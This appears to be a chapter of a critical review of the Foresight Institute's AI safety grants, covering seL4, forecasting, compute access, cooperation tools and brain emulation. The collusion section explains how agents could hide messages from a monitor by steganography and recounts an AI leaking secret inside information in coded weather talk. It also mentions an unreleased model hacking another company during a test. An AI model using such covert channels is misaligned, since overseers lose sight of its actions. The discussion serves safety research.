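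The Foresight Institute's answer is to use AI to shorten the research. In an early September version of the call, it asked for projects that would previously have been too slow or expensive, and for narrow obstacles that somebody could remove and test. This approach is reasonable for simulation and design, but physical experiments are harder to speed up. For example, testing whether an organ still works after a year in storage takes at least a year.

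Applicants can also divide a distant goal into smaller ones. A brain emulation project might qualify by making it cheaper to correct maps of nerve cells, even if it came nowhere near emulating a brain. But researchers may choose whatever produces a result in time. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's scientists, who took more risks and had more successes than comparable NIH grantees, had about five years of funding and a good chance of renewal. The Foresight Institute asks for similarly bold work from people with $30,000 to $100,000, a three-year horizon and no assurance that the programme will still cover their subject when they reapply.

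The institute would have struggled to fund its founding project, molecular manufacturing, under these criteria. In 1986 nobody could have promised a useful step towards an assembler within three years, and forty years later nobody has built one. The institute may have learned from this to ask for evidence sooner. But if molecular manufacturing was worth four decades of patience, a rule that favours quick results would have been a mistake for most of that time.

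### A security grant: Gernot Heiser

The Foresight Institute lists Gernot Heiser, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, as a past grantee but gives no amount, date or project. Heiser leads the group that created seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use the computer's memory and hardware. The group has proved mathematically that seL4 enforces these limits. If an attacker or an AI agent takes over one program on a computer running seL4, the kernel can still keep the intruder out of the others.

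That protection has a gap, which Trustworthy Systems explains in *Time Protection*. Programs on the same processor share a cache, a small and very fast memory. When a program that handles a secret uses the cache, it pushes out some of another program's data. The second program can then time how long it takes to reread its own data. A slow read shows that the first program used that part of the cache, and enough of these measurements can reveal an encryption key, even though neither program read the other's memory.

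The group's remedy is to clear the shared parts of the processor at every switch between programs that should stay separate, and to make each switch take a fixed time. Clearing the larger caches would be too slow, so the group divides them between programs instead. Current processors do not allow complete protection, so partners at ETH Zurich designed an extra instruction, fence.t, that clears the remaining traces. The group is still working on a proof that the whole system leaks nothing through timing.

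There is no sign that the Foresight Institute funded this research. The research group names the Australian Research Council and a US Air Force research office as its earlier supporters. The work stopped when the Australian money ran out and restarted in 2025 with a grant from Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency for security research. A small grant could have been valuable during the gap.

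Other work on seL4 has continued. In August 2026 the group released new versions of its main software, including LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 that now comes with an example firewall, according to Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2026). Nothing in the release notes connects this software with the institute either.

Heiser's field was also less neglected than the institute's criteria suggest. A year before the institute's programme began, UNSW (2022) announced that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would fund the group's work on seL4. Trustworthy Systems also lists Google, the carmaker NIO and several government bodies among its recent sponsors.

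Heiser's group already had many sponsors. If AI companies eventually adopt its methods, the Foresight Institute's work introducing the group to people who work on AI may have mattered more than a grant. The institute's *Gernot Heiser* page has recordings of talks from 2021 and 2022, and the institute named seL4 as a model in its November 2024 announcement and its January 2025 rules. In July 2026 Rob Sison, a member of the group, gave an introduction to seL4 at the institute's workshop on secure AI, according to Trustworthy Systems.

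The institute has described some of its other security grants more fully. Its *Security technologies for securing AI systems* mentions a project to measure how well language models can hack, using exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system. Another grant supported OpenMined's work with Britain's AI Safety Institute on ways to study AI systems without exposing confidential data. These descriptions are plans in the grantees' own words and don't show what the grants achieved.

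### A forecasting grant: Benjamin Wilson at Metaculus

Benjamin Wilson works at Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems predict events and earn points for accuracy. He was one of the institute's grantees by autumn 2025, but again no amount or project is listed.

His grant probably came under the area the institute added in November 2024. In its May 2025 guidelines, the Foresight Institute asked for AI systems that improve forecasts of technological and global risks, including platforms that keep their forecasts up to date. Metaculus has run contests between professional forecasters and AI forecasting systems. Progress in this area is unusually easy to check because events show whose forecasts were right.

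But better scores for the bots would not show that the grant had worked, because they could come from stronger language models, which AI companies pay to develop, or from the people who build the bots. Metaculus might also have run its contests without the grant. If the money helped Wilson organise them or write tools for bot builders, it helped people measure the bots' progress and perhaps speed it up. Good measurement is worth paying for, especially if governments and companies start to rely on automated forecasts.

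Coefficient Giving, which has far more money than the Foresight Institute, also issued a call for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. It considered whether such tools might speed up dangerous AI progress, for example by producing useful training data or by giving developers another test to compete on. It judged that the benefits probably outweighed the risk because the sums were modest and the tools could make AI systems more accurate and transparent. The same argument would apply to the institute's smaller grants.

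### Local compute and open release

The institute begins its case for local compute with the claim that five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. Researchers who rent from them may have to expose private data or pay sharply higher prices, or may lose access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, adds that training a leading model now costs billions of dollars, which almost no university can afford. He thinks the incentives of a few organisations are concentrating power without anyone planning it.

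The fear of losing access became more concrete in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. The institute cites this episode in its call. Local computers would have let researchers keep using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but not the two models that Anthropic withdrew.

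Chatham House goes too far in its stronger claim that only wider access to AI can reduce the danger of concentrated power, because competition law, public oversight and independent audits could also limit what a few companies do. However, independent researchers do need some access to AI to check the companies' safety claims.

Concentration also has an advantage for safety. A government can find a few enormous data centres and regulate their owners, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains. Until recently, developers had to put the chips for a large training run close together, because the chips exchange huge amounts of data as they learn. Newer methods let each site work for longer before it shares its results, so slower connections are enough. A group of volunteers could then train a model over the internet, with no central operator for a government to regulate.

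A grant of $100,000 would not buy a noticeable fraction of the computers needed to train a leading model, so a home cluster poses little danger of this kind and does almost nothing to reduce the five companies' share. It can run an existing model in private. This protects a hospital's records or a journalist's sources, but it also means that no company can see what the user is doing and stop them. A company that provides a model over the internet can close the account of somebody who is using it to plan an attack. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back, and they can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

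Supporters of openness also disagree about how far it should go. More than twenty companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have warned the US government against restricting open-weight models too early. James Landay of Stanford University argues in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* that open weights do not let scientists see how developers built a model or what data they used. Full openness would make research easier to check, but it would also give more help to anyone who wanted to build a dangerous version.

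The Foresight Institute accepts that open source and open compute "can be dangerous in some ways". In its call in early September 2026, the institute warned only about centralisation, but in a later version it also warned about AI with "civilization-destroying capabilities". The institute has a good case for giving safety researchers computers of their own, since the models they would run are already public and the work needs privacy. Its case for compulsory open source is weaker. A grantee who built an AI tool for finding flaws in software would have to release it to attackers as well as defenders, possibly before anyone had fixed the flaws. The exception the institute allowed in the spring would have let that grantee delay the release.

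## Funding research on cooperation among people and AI systems

The Foresight Institute believes that inventions can improve cooperation. People miss out on useful deals because they never find the right partner, cannot agree on terms or do not trust each other to keep a promise. Contracts, money and courts have reduced these problems, and the institute hopes that software will reduce them further. It also expects AI systems to bargain with people and with one another, and thinks that better tools for cooperation would make such bargaining safer.

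### Markets inside computers

The idea goes back to three 1988 papers by Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller, who later received one of the institute's AI grants. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed that programs should buy memory, processor time and services from one another. Operating systems usually shared out these resources by fixed rules that didn't account for which jobs mattered most. Under one common rule, every running program gets an equal turn on the processor, so a program can take more than its share by starting copies of itself. In a market, it would have to pay for each copy's processor time.

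Prices would also tell programs how badly others needed something. Suppose a program has worked out an answer that other programs often request. It should keep the answer in memory if

hourly cost of storage < requests per hour × cost of working out the answer again

If storing an answer costs 3 cents an hour, each recalculation costs 1 cent and five requests for it arrive every hour, the program should keep the answer. If other programs then need memory urgently and the price of storage rises to 8 cents an hour, it should delete the answer. No central planner has to work this out.

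Miller and Drexler expected markets to work only for fairly large transactions, because bargaining over a tiny task would use more resources than it saved. They were probably right. Cloud-computing companies now sell spare capacity at prices that vary with demand, but the programs on a laptop do not bid against one another for memory.

### Programs with only the permissions they need

Markets depend on property rights, and Miller and Drexler wanted similar protection for programs, so that no program could read or change another's contents unless the other program allowed it. They relied on capability security, in which a program can use a resource only if it holds a specific permission that it cannot forge. A program can get this permission from its own creator, from another program that already has it, or by creating the resource itself.

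The computer scientist Norm Hardy showed why capability security matters with a problem he called the "confused deputy". A compiler, a program that turns written code into working software, had permission to write to a folder that also held a company's billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file asked the compiler to save output under that file's name. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the records. With capability security, the user would have had to supply a permission for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing file. An AI assistant with access to its owner's email can also become a confused deputy if it follows instructions in a stranger's message.

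Hardy applied the principle in KeyKOS, an operating system that ran on ordinary hardware. Gernot Heiser's seL4 also uses capabilities. But such systems don't protect users who click "allow" on every request, and the Foresight Institute set up a prize in Hardy's name to encourage designs that make the secure choice the easy one. The prize pays $10,000 a year, according to the institute's *Norm Hardy Prize* page.

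In Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize for usable security*, Miller argued that voluntary cooperation means little unless people understand what they are agreeing to. He proposed the prize because he thought the whole problem was too large for the institute to tackle. He suggested judging the prize by whether widely used systems later adopted the winners' designs.

The first award, in 2023, went to Covid Watch, a group that developed a private way for phones to warn people of possible exposure to COVID-19. The 2025 award went to Pardis Emami-Naeini, Lorrie Cranor and Yuvraj Agarwal for a label showing buyers how a smart-home device handles security updates, passwords and data. Their work influenced the US Cyber Trust Mark, a federal labelling scheme, so it arguably passes Miller's test. But it had that influence before the institute gave the prize, so the prize can't be credited with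 it. The label also differs from Hardy's own work because it describes a device without limiting what the device can do.

### Deals that leave nobody worse off

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, 2022) extended these ideas from programs to people, institutions and AI systems. The book's ideal is voluntary cooperation that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, by their own standards (a Pareto improvement). Duettmann (2024) recommended the updated online version as context for the institute's AI grants.

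Suppose a university laboratory and an animation studio own a computer cluster together, and each may use half of it at any time. The lab wants the studio's half on weeknights, and the studio wants the lab's half at weekends. Each has an AI agent, which works out what the possible changes are worth to its owner per week:

| Change | Lab | Studio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio gives up weeknights | +$800 | −$300 | +$500 |
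| Lab gives up weekends | −$200 | +$500 | +$300 |
| Both | +$600 | +$200 | +$800 |

Two changes that would each leave one owner worse off can benefit both owners if made together. People often miss such deals because they bargain over one issue at a time or hide how much they want something. Software could search thousands of combinations, and a trusted go-between could compare the owners' real preferences without revealing them.

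The owners still have to trust each other. If either can secretly keep using the hours it gave up, the possible results are:

| | Studio keeps its promise | Studio cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab keeps its promise** | Lab +$600, studio +$200 | Lab −$200, studio +$500 |
| **Lab cheats** | Lab +$800, studio −$300 | No gain for either |

The lab gains $200 by cheating and the studio gains $300, whatever the other does. If each expects the other to cheat, they will not make the deal and will lose the $800 it would have created.

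Secure software can remove this temptation. Each owner transfers its permission for the agreed hours, and the cluster cannot run a job without a permission. Miller and Drexler noted that a computer can make a rule impossible to break, rather than only punishing people who break it, as the law does.

Promises about the outside world need some other guarantee, such as a deposit. If each owner deposited $350 with a program that neither controlled, and would forfeit it by cheating, both would do better by keeping their word. But the program would have to identify who had cheated, and a false report could cost an honest owner $350.

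### Many AI systems or one

Duettmann and her co-authors use the same reasoning to argue that many AI systems checking one another would be safer than a single dominant one. A government that expected a rival to build a dominant system would have a reason to attack first, even if such a system was impossible to build. If somebody did build one, everyone's future would depend on whether its goals were right, and people have never agreed on what the right goals are.

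If many systems have similar power, nobody has to settle that question in advance. A system has to trade for more resources because the others can stop it from taking them. The book compares this to the US Constitution, which gives each office limited powers and lets the offices check one another. Its drafters cared more about preventing tyranny than about finding perfect rulers.

The number of systems matters less than how different they are. Suppose three AI systems each check a plan, and each misses a dangerous plan 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous plan in 1,000. But if they are copies of one model, they may all miss the same one in ten. Since a few companies build the leading models, often by similar methods, the real figure is probably in between.

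### Collusion and races

AI systems that are supposed to check one another may instead work together against people. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that "individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems", so testing each agent separately is not enough. It also warns that a monitor may find nothing wrong even if it can read every message the agents exchange.

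Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, shows how this could happen. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write "sunny" or "cloudy" next. A sender can encrypt a secret as a string of random-looking 0s and 1s, then write "sunny" for 0 and "cloudy" for 1. An outsider sees each word about half the time, as usual, but a receiver with the same model and key can read the secret. In real models, two words are rarely equally likely, so practical methods are more complicated.

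*Gaming the Future* describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI negative inside information about Microsoft and told it to keep the information secret, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When somebody asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Another AI decoded the hint and based its advice on it. The experiment shows that models can pass on a secret in code, though the researchers had set up the conditions for it.

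People can misuse tools for cooperation. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* supports developing such tools but warns that confidential versions could help companies fix prices or plotters organise a coup.

Restricting what agents can do is a better defence against collusion than trying to catch every secret message. Two agents may agree to steal money, but they cannot do it if neither has permission to make payments. This defence weakens as people give agents more permissions to make them more useful.

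Having many AI developers may also encourage them to race, because each could gain customers or military power by skipping safety tests. *Gaming the Future* argues that the real danger is the use of AI for force, and that ordinary commercial competition is mostly beneficial. It recommends protecting computers and physical infrastructure from attack, but this would not stop a company from peacefully releasing a dangerous product to beat its rivals. Companies could agree on common tests, but each would be tempted to break the agreement and would need a way to verify that the others had complied. A single dominant project would avoid this problem once it had won, but the contest to become that project could be the most dangerous race.

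### Bargaining with stronger systems

People may have little to offer AI systems that are better than they are at almost everything. Critics of the many-systems argument point to orangutans, which have gained very little from the growth of voluntary trade among humans. Duettmann and her co-authors reply that, because of comparative advantage, even a system that is better at every task can gain by concentrating on some tasks and trading for the rest.

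That reply shows only that some trade could be worthwhile, and people might earn too little from it to live on. Even in a deal that looks fair, the stronger bargainer can take nearly all the benefit. If the studio's agent were much more skilful, it could demand $599 a week from the lab. The lab would gain $1 and the studio $799, and the deal would still be a Pareto improvement. People also misjudge what is good for them, and a persuasive AI could talk them into a deal they later regret.

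In its latest call, the Foresight Institute suggests building cooperation on boundaries that everyone respects, an idea it takes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. People and AI systems could cooperate without sharing the same values, as long as they agreed on limits around things such as a person's body, home or private data. Anyone who refused a deal would still have something secure to fall back on. People could also have their own AI agents bargain for them.

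Both ideas would help, but somebody has to enforce the boundaries. If AI systems eventually do most of the enforcing, people will depend on those systems to keep respecting the boundaries, which is close to the alignment problem the argument was supposed to avoid. The American founders were balancing the ambitions of people with similar abilities. The case for many systems is therefore more convincing while AI still depends on people than once it no longer does.

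### What the calls ask for

In its 2025 call on this subject, the Foresight Institute asked for AI that helps people negotiate and mediate, agents that find and enforce deals that benefit everyone, and tools that help large groups reach decisions. It also asked for ways to prevent collusion and manipulation, including the tyranny of a majority. It preferred prototypes that people could test in realistic settings to purely theoretical work, and wanted designs that protect weaker participants.

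The 2026 call keeps most of this and adds AI insurance. Insurers would also check AI companies, independently of both the companies and the government, and would have their own money at stake. To set prices, they would need to know about a company's security, near misses and internal use of its models, so the institute wants ways to share this information without exposing trade secrets. It also suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The institute mentions a case in the summer of 2026 when an unreleased model hacked into another company during a test and nobody was required to report it. Even so, it plans smaller grants for insurance than for most other subjects in the call.

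### Finding common ground

Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, a past grantee, studies social choice, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, examines how an AI system should choose a statement that a divided group can accept. The paper acknowledges grants from the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds similar research.

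An existing tool, the Habermas machine, drafts statements for a group and uses a voting rule to pick one. Its rule favours majorities, so a narrow majority can override everyone else. Chooi and colleagues give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group can block a statement if there is a large enough set of alternatives that all its members prefer:

share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − group's share of voters + ε

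When ε is zero, 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. A larger ε makes blocking harder. Each statement's score is the smallest ε at which no group can block it, so a score near zero means the statement is good common ground.

To find such a statement, the researchers collect many candidates, then pick voters at random, one at a time, and remove each voter's least favourite until one statement is left. The number of statements and voters they need does not depend on the size of the population. By their formula, they need about 10,800 of each to be 95% confident of a score no higher than 0.1. But the first voter would have to pick a least favourite from 10,800 statements, which no real person would do.

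The experiments used much smaller samples. For each of six political topics, a language model played 100 voters with different invented backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all the statements from each voter's point of view. The selection methods used only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, a rule closely related to the one above averaged 0.0008, compared with 0.0108 for the Habermas machine's rule. Picking the statement with the most first-choice votes averaged 0.0865, worse than picking one at random.

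The researchers also asked a language model to write a compromise itself, then repeated the test with only conservative voters:

| Method, on abortion | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The model did well with a mixed group but badly with the conservative one, probably because it was trained for the general public. A chatbot used as a neutral mediator may therefore work poorly for some groups.

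The veto rule had an advantage because the researchers scored every method by the standard this rule tries to meet. Simulated voters may also be more consistent than real ones. The researchers found the same order among the ordinary voting rules in real preference data, but nobody has yet shown that real opponents would be happier with the statements the veto rule selects.

A later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), treats alignment itself as a social choice problem. It acknowledges funding from the same two charities, the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Because the paper had four funders, it is hard to tell what the institute's share made possible.

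### Testing for collusion

Another Foresight Institute grant supports tests of whether AI agents can collude. According to the institute's project descriptions, the researchers planned to examine whether agents could pass hidden messages while an overseer tried to catch them, and how models exploit one another in negotiations. A separate project aimed to detect collusion in large populations of agents by observing only some of their actions. Both projects address the main weakness of the many-systems argument, but the institute's descriptions don't include results.

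Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, who led *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, is also a past grantee. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page lists the institute among the funders from whom he has raised more than $4 million. It also credits him with solving a 25-year-old problem in perfectly secure steganography. Neither organisation says which project the institute funded, but it cannot have been the steganography result, which he and his colleagues published in 2022, the year before the institute's AI grants began.

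### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation was already funding this field. It started in 2021 with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss charity later called Polaris Ventures, after Allan Dafoe and other researchers set out the field's main open problems. Its grants are often larger than the Foresight Institute's. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT for a contest in which AI agents had to cooperate, and $150,974 to Eugene Vinitsky at New York University for work on agents that adapt quickly to new teammates.

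The foundation also publishes research. Its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), argued that groups of AI agents can fail in ways that single systems do not, for example through collusion, conflict or instability that spreads from one agent to another.

That report helped to inspire a much larger programme. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call worth up to $10 million with the foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's ARIA, supported by Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* page set a deadline of 8 August and promised decisions in the autumn. The money is for research on large networks of agents that belong to different people or companies. Both this fund and the Foresight Institute cover that subject,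 but on different terms:

| | Foresight Institute, October 2026 | Joint fund |
|---|---|---|
| Usual grant | $30,000–100,000 | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–1 million |
| Project length | Milestones within 1–3 years | 1–2 years |
| Companies | Can apply | Only as partners of non-profits |
| Independent researchers | Can apply | Need a non-profit to manage the money |
| Rights to the results | Must be open source | Usually stay with the grantee |

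The joint fund also considers scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team and the budget. Its most distinctive criterion is whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* calls this "philanthropic fit". For example, a company that sells AI agents has good reason to stop them from making mistakes for its customers, but less reason to study how they interact with a rival's agents. The criterion is a sharper test of additionality than the Foresight Institute's general claim that its areas are neglected, because the fund applies it to each proposal. However, it does not test whether another charity would pay for the work.

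Several charities now fund the same people. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid for Schroeder de Witt's early post at an Oxford laboratory and, like the Foresight Institute, supported Procaccia's work. The institute also lists Chandler Smith of the Cooperative AI Foundation among its grantees. In 1988 hardly anyone was paying for research on cooperation among software agents, but by 2026 a university team could apply for $1 million. The institute's small grants now make the most difference for people the joint fund excludes, such as start-ups and independent researchers without a sponsor.

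## Funding brain emulation as a route to safer AI

Whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software, is the clearest example of a distant technology that the Foresight Institute funds for AI safety. When the institute launched its AI grants in 2023, it hoped researchers could speed up this work enough for software minds with human values to exist in time to reduce the danger from AGI. Foresight Institute's *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* calls this "a re-ordering of technology arrival".

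The plan goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Nick Bostrom and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who later chaired the institute's workshops on the subject. They distinguished emulation from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain. An emulation must also reproduce, at some chosen level of detail, the processes inside the brain that cause those outputs.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a brain emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

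### From a brain to a program

The usual method of scanning a brain destroys it. Technicians first preserve the brain with chemicals that fix the cells in place. They then have to image its synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. An electron microscope can do this if they cut the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick.

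Expansion microscopy uses ordinary light instead. Light microscopes blur together points closer than about 250 nanometres, so researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells. If the gel expands the tissue 16-fold in every direction, two points 16 nanometres apart end up 256 nanometres apart, far enough for the microscope to separate them. Researchers can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot distinguish.

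Software next traces each neuron through the images and lists its connections, producing a wiring diagram, or connectome. The software makes mistakes, so people have to proofread the diagram. In one cubic millimetre of human brain, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026. At that rate, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

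Researchers then turn the diagram into equations. In a simple model, each neuron has a running total. An incoming signal raises or lowers the total by the strength of the connection, the total decays over time, and the neuron fires when the total passes a threshold. The diagram shows which neurons connect but gives only limited information about how strongly, so researchers also need recordings from living brains to set the model's numbers and test it. Finally, a computer runs the equations, ideally linked to a real or simulated body.

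Learning is especially hard to model. Most current models freeze the strength of every connection, so they cannot form new memories. An emulation that learns would need the rules for how synapses change over hours and days, which depend on genes, hormones and sleep. Researchers cannot observe those changes closely in an intact brain because the imaging methods with enough detail destroy the tissue. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble a person after long-term drug use, recognisable but with altered emotions and personality. That would be a serious fault in a mind built for its values.

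### Lo-fi emulation

Low-fidelity, or "lo-fi", emulation skips most of these steps. Researchers record an animal's behaviour and brain activity, then train a machine-learning model to predict both, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist at the AI institute Mila, estimated that a million hours of brain recordings would correspond to about a trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models train on.

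One group at Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) proposed to record a mouse's whole life on video and audio and train a model to act as its virtual twin. The group would then scan the mouse's brain and compare the twin's reactions to new tasks with those of the living animal. The proposal is attractive because this comparison could show that the twin does not behave like the mouse. The group estimated the cost at about $10 million.

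Many lo-fi emulations would be simulations by the roadmap's definition. They would be least reliable in situations unlike their training data, which are the ones that worry AI safety researchers most. Ordinary language models also learn from an enormous record of human behaviour, so supporters of lo-fi emulation need to show that brain recordings add something important that text lacks.

In 2025, Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* prioritised practical approaches such as lo-fi emulation "over costly long-term research". The October 2026 call is open to both.

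### Why an emulation might be safer

The main argument for funding brain emulation is that an emulation would inherit human values, so nobody would have to write them down or train them into a machine. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports that some participants described accurate emulations as "aligned by default".

Copying human values would not be enough to make emulations safe. A faithful copy of a person would also inherit that person's ambition, prejudice and capacity for cruelty, and people with great power often use it badly. Values could change after copying, too. Maria Avramidou of Oxford told the workshop that natural selection could act on emulations. If some copied themselves more readily than others, their descendants would become more common, whether or not they cared about biological humans. She suggested shaping the environment so that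 emulations benefit from cooperating.

A second claim is that people could understand an emulation more easily than an ordinary AI. The Foresight Institute called emulations "interpretable and alignable" in its 2025 rules. An emulation would let researchers do things they cannot do to a living brain, such as record every neuron, rerun the same moment or switch off one cell at a time. They can already do all this to an artificial neural network and still struggle to explain its behaviour. Familiarity with human motives would help people to predict an emulation, but copying a brain would not explain how it works.

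Emulations might also help people keep up with AI. Many copies of a trusted scientist could work at once, perhaps faster than the original. The computing requirements make this look difficult at first. The memo estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, mainly because of the memory required. It projects that the world will have about 40 million such chips by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, 1% of that supply could run 20 emulations, and all of it could run only 2,000.

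A more modest argument does not depend on emulation. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, written by Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne for the American think tank IFP in 2025, proposes mapping the circuits that reward mammals for bonding, parenting and play. AI developers might then use what they learn to design better reward signals. The plan would cost $150 million over five years and cover five brains: a male and a female mouse, a pair-bonding prairie vole, a territorial tree shrew and a highly cooperative naked mole-rat. This could produce useful knowledge much sooner than an emulation could. However, nobody has shown that a wiring diagram would reveal how to give an AI stable motives, and the same animals have circuits for aggression.

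### It may arrive too late

As the 2023 workshop report sets out, the institute's strategy works only if AGI does not arrive very soon, funding can speed up emulation substantially, and the work does not create worse dangers.

The first two look doubtful. Participants in 2024 estimated that a detailed human emulation would take about ten years of research and then about five years to build. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

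Some researchers have been much more hopeful. In 2023, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years and said a scan could take one year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, researchers still have no complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain.

AGI could speed up the work, but people or robots would still have to preserve, slice, stain and image physical tissue. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on a mouse before destroying a human brain. The memo estimates this would take about six months if everything went right, and more likely over a year. Emulations that arrived after AGI might still have uses, such as helping people settle what they value, but they would be too late to guide the first AGI systems. The institute gives this as its reason for funding emulation now.

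### It may speed up unsafe AI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took seriously the hope that emulations would inherit human motives and that people would understand them better than other AI. But he warned that research towards emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows methods from the brain without copying anyone's values. He thought neuromorphic AI could be more dangerous than either an emulation or an ordinary AI. He also pointed out that emulations would not end the danger from AI, because the world would still face a second transition when AI overtook them.

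Brain-mapping researchers themselves advertise the benefits for AI. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) suggests that a mouse connectome could provide blueprints for AI that learns continually and uses less energy. It also mentions safety, but a company could use the discoveries about learning and energy and ignore those about safety.

Funding emulation may speed up AGI only slightly. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. Many of the memo's calculations relied on the AI model Claude, which also wrote most of the appendix containing this one, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The argument for a small effect is still persuasive for work on microscopes and tissue, but it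 is weaker for lo-fi emulation and for studies of how brains learn, which aim to find methods that work in software.

### Copies, workers and suffering

An accurate emulation would probably have a strong claim to moral consideration. The philosopher Robert Long argued at the 2023 workshop that this claim was easier to make for emulations than for other AI systems because emulations would share so much with humans. This creates a problem for the safety plan, because the more faithfully an emulation copied a person, the more reason there would be to trust its values, but the harder it would be to justify owning it, confining it or switching it off.

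Owners would also have strong reasons to exploit emulations. The economist Robin Hanson predicts that if emulation became cheap, most emulations would be copies of the most productive humans. They would have beautiful virtual bodies and no hunger, pain or disease, but would work long hours for subsistence wages. Because owners could make another copy whenever work was available, competition would push wages down to the cost of running an emulation. Jacob Cannell, another speaker, said the two main motives for developing uploaded brains were to use them as workers and to continue a person's life.

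Early, failed attempts at emulation might be conscious and in distress but unable to communicate it. Researchers would have less reason to assume that lo-fi models felt anything, but could not rule it out. The Foresight Institute recorded failed uploads, privacy breaches and the mistreatment of conscious emulations as concerns, and called for standards for recognising sentience. It makes sense to agree on such standards before emulations have owners who would profit from weak ones.

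### What researchers have mapped and simulated

Researchers have made far more progress with small animals than with mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed five species:

| Animal | Wiring | Recordings from living animals | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, in about ten datasets | About half of the neurons | Basic movement |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Control of eye position, reactions to moving surroundings |
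| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain | Tens of thousands of neurons | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | Up to about a million neurons | Detailed patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small areas, in patients | Brain-sized networks of simplified neurons, as computing tests |

The fly is the largest success so far. Its map covers about 130,000 neurons (Princeton University, 2024) and roughly 50 million synapses. Models that use the map have correctly predicted how some neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring constrains behaviour, but the models do not reproduce everything a fly does, and they leave out much of the brain's chemistry.

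The mapped piece of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, experts had fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Current projects aim to map 10 mm³, about 2–3% of a mouse brain.

A wiring diagram alone may not be enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had one for the worm C. elegans since 1986, but they still cannot emulate the worm faithfully, even though it has only 302 neurons. According to the memo, the most advanced model reproduces basic movement with fixed connections, but it does not learn and is not a copy of any individual worm.

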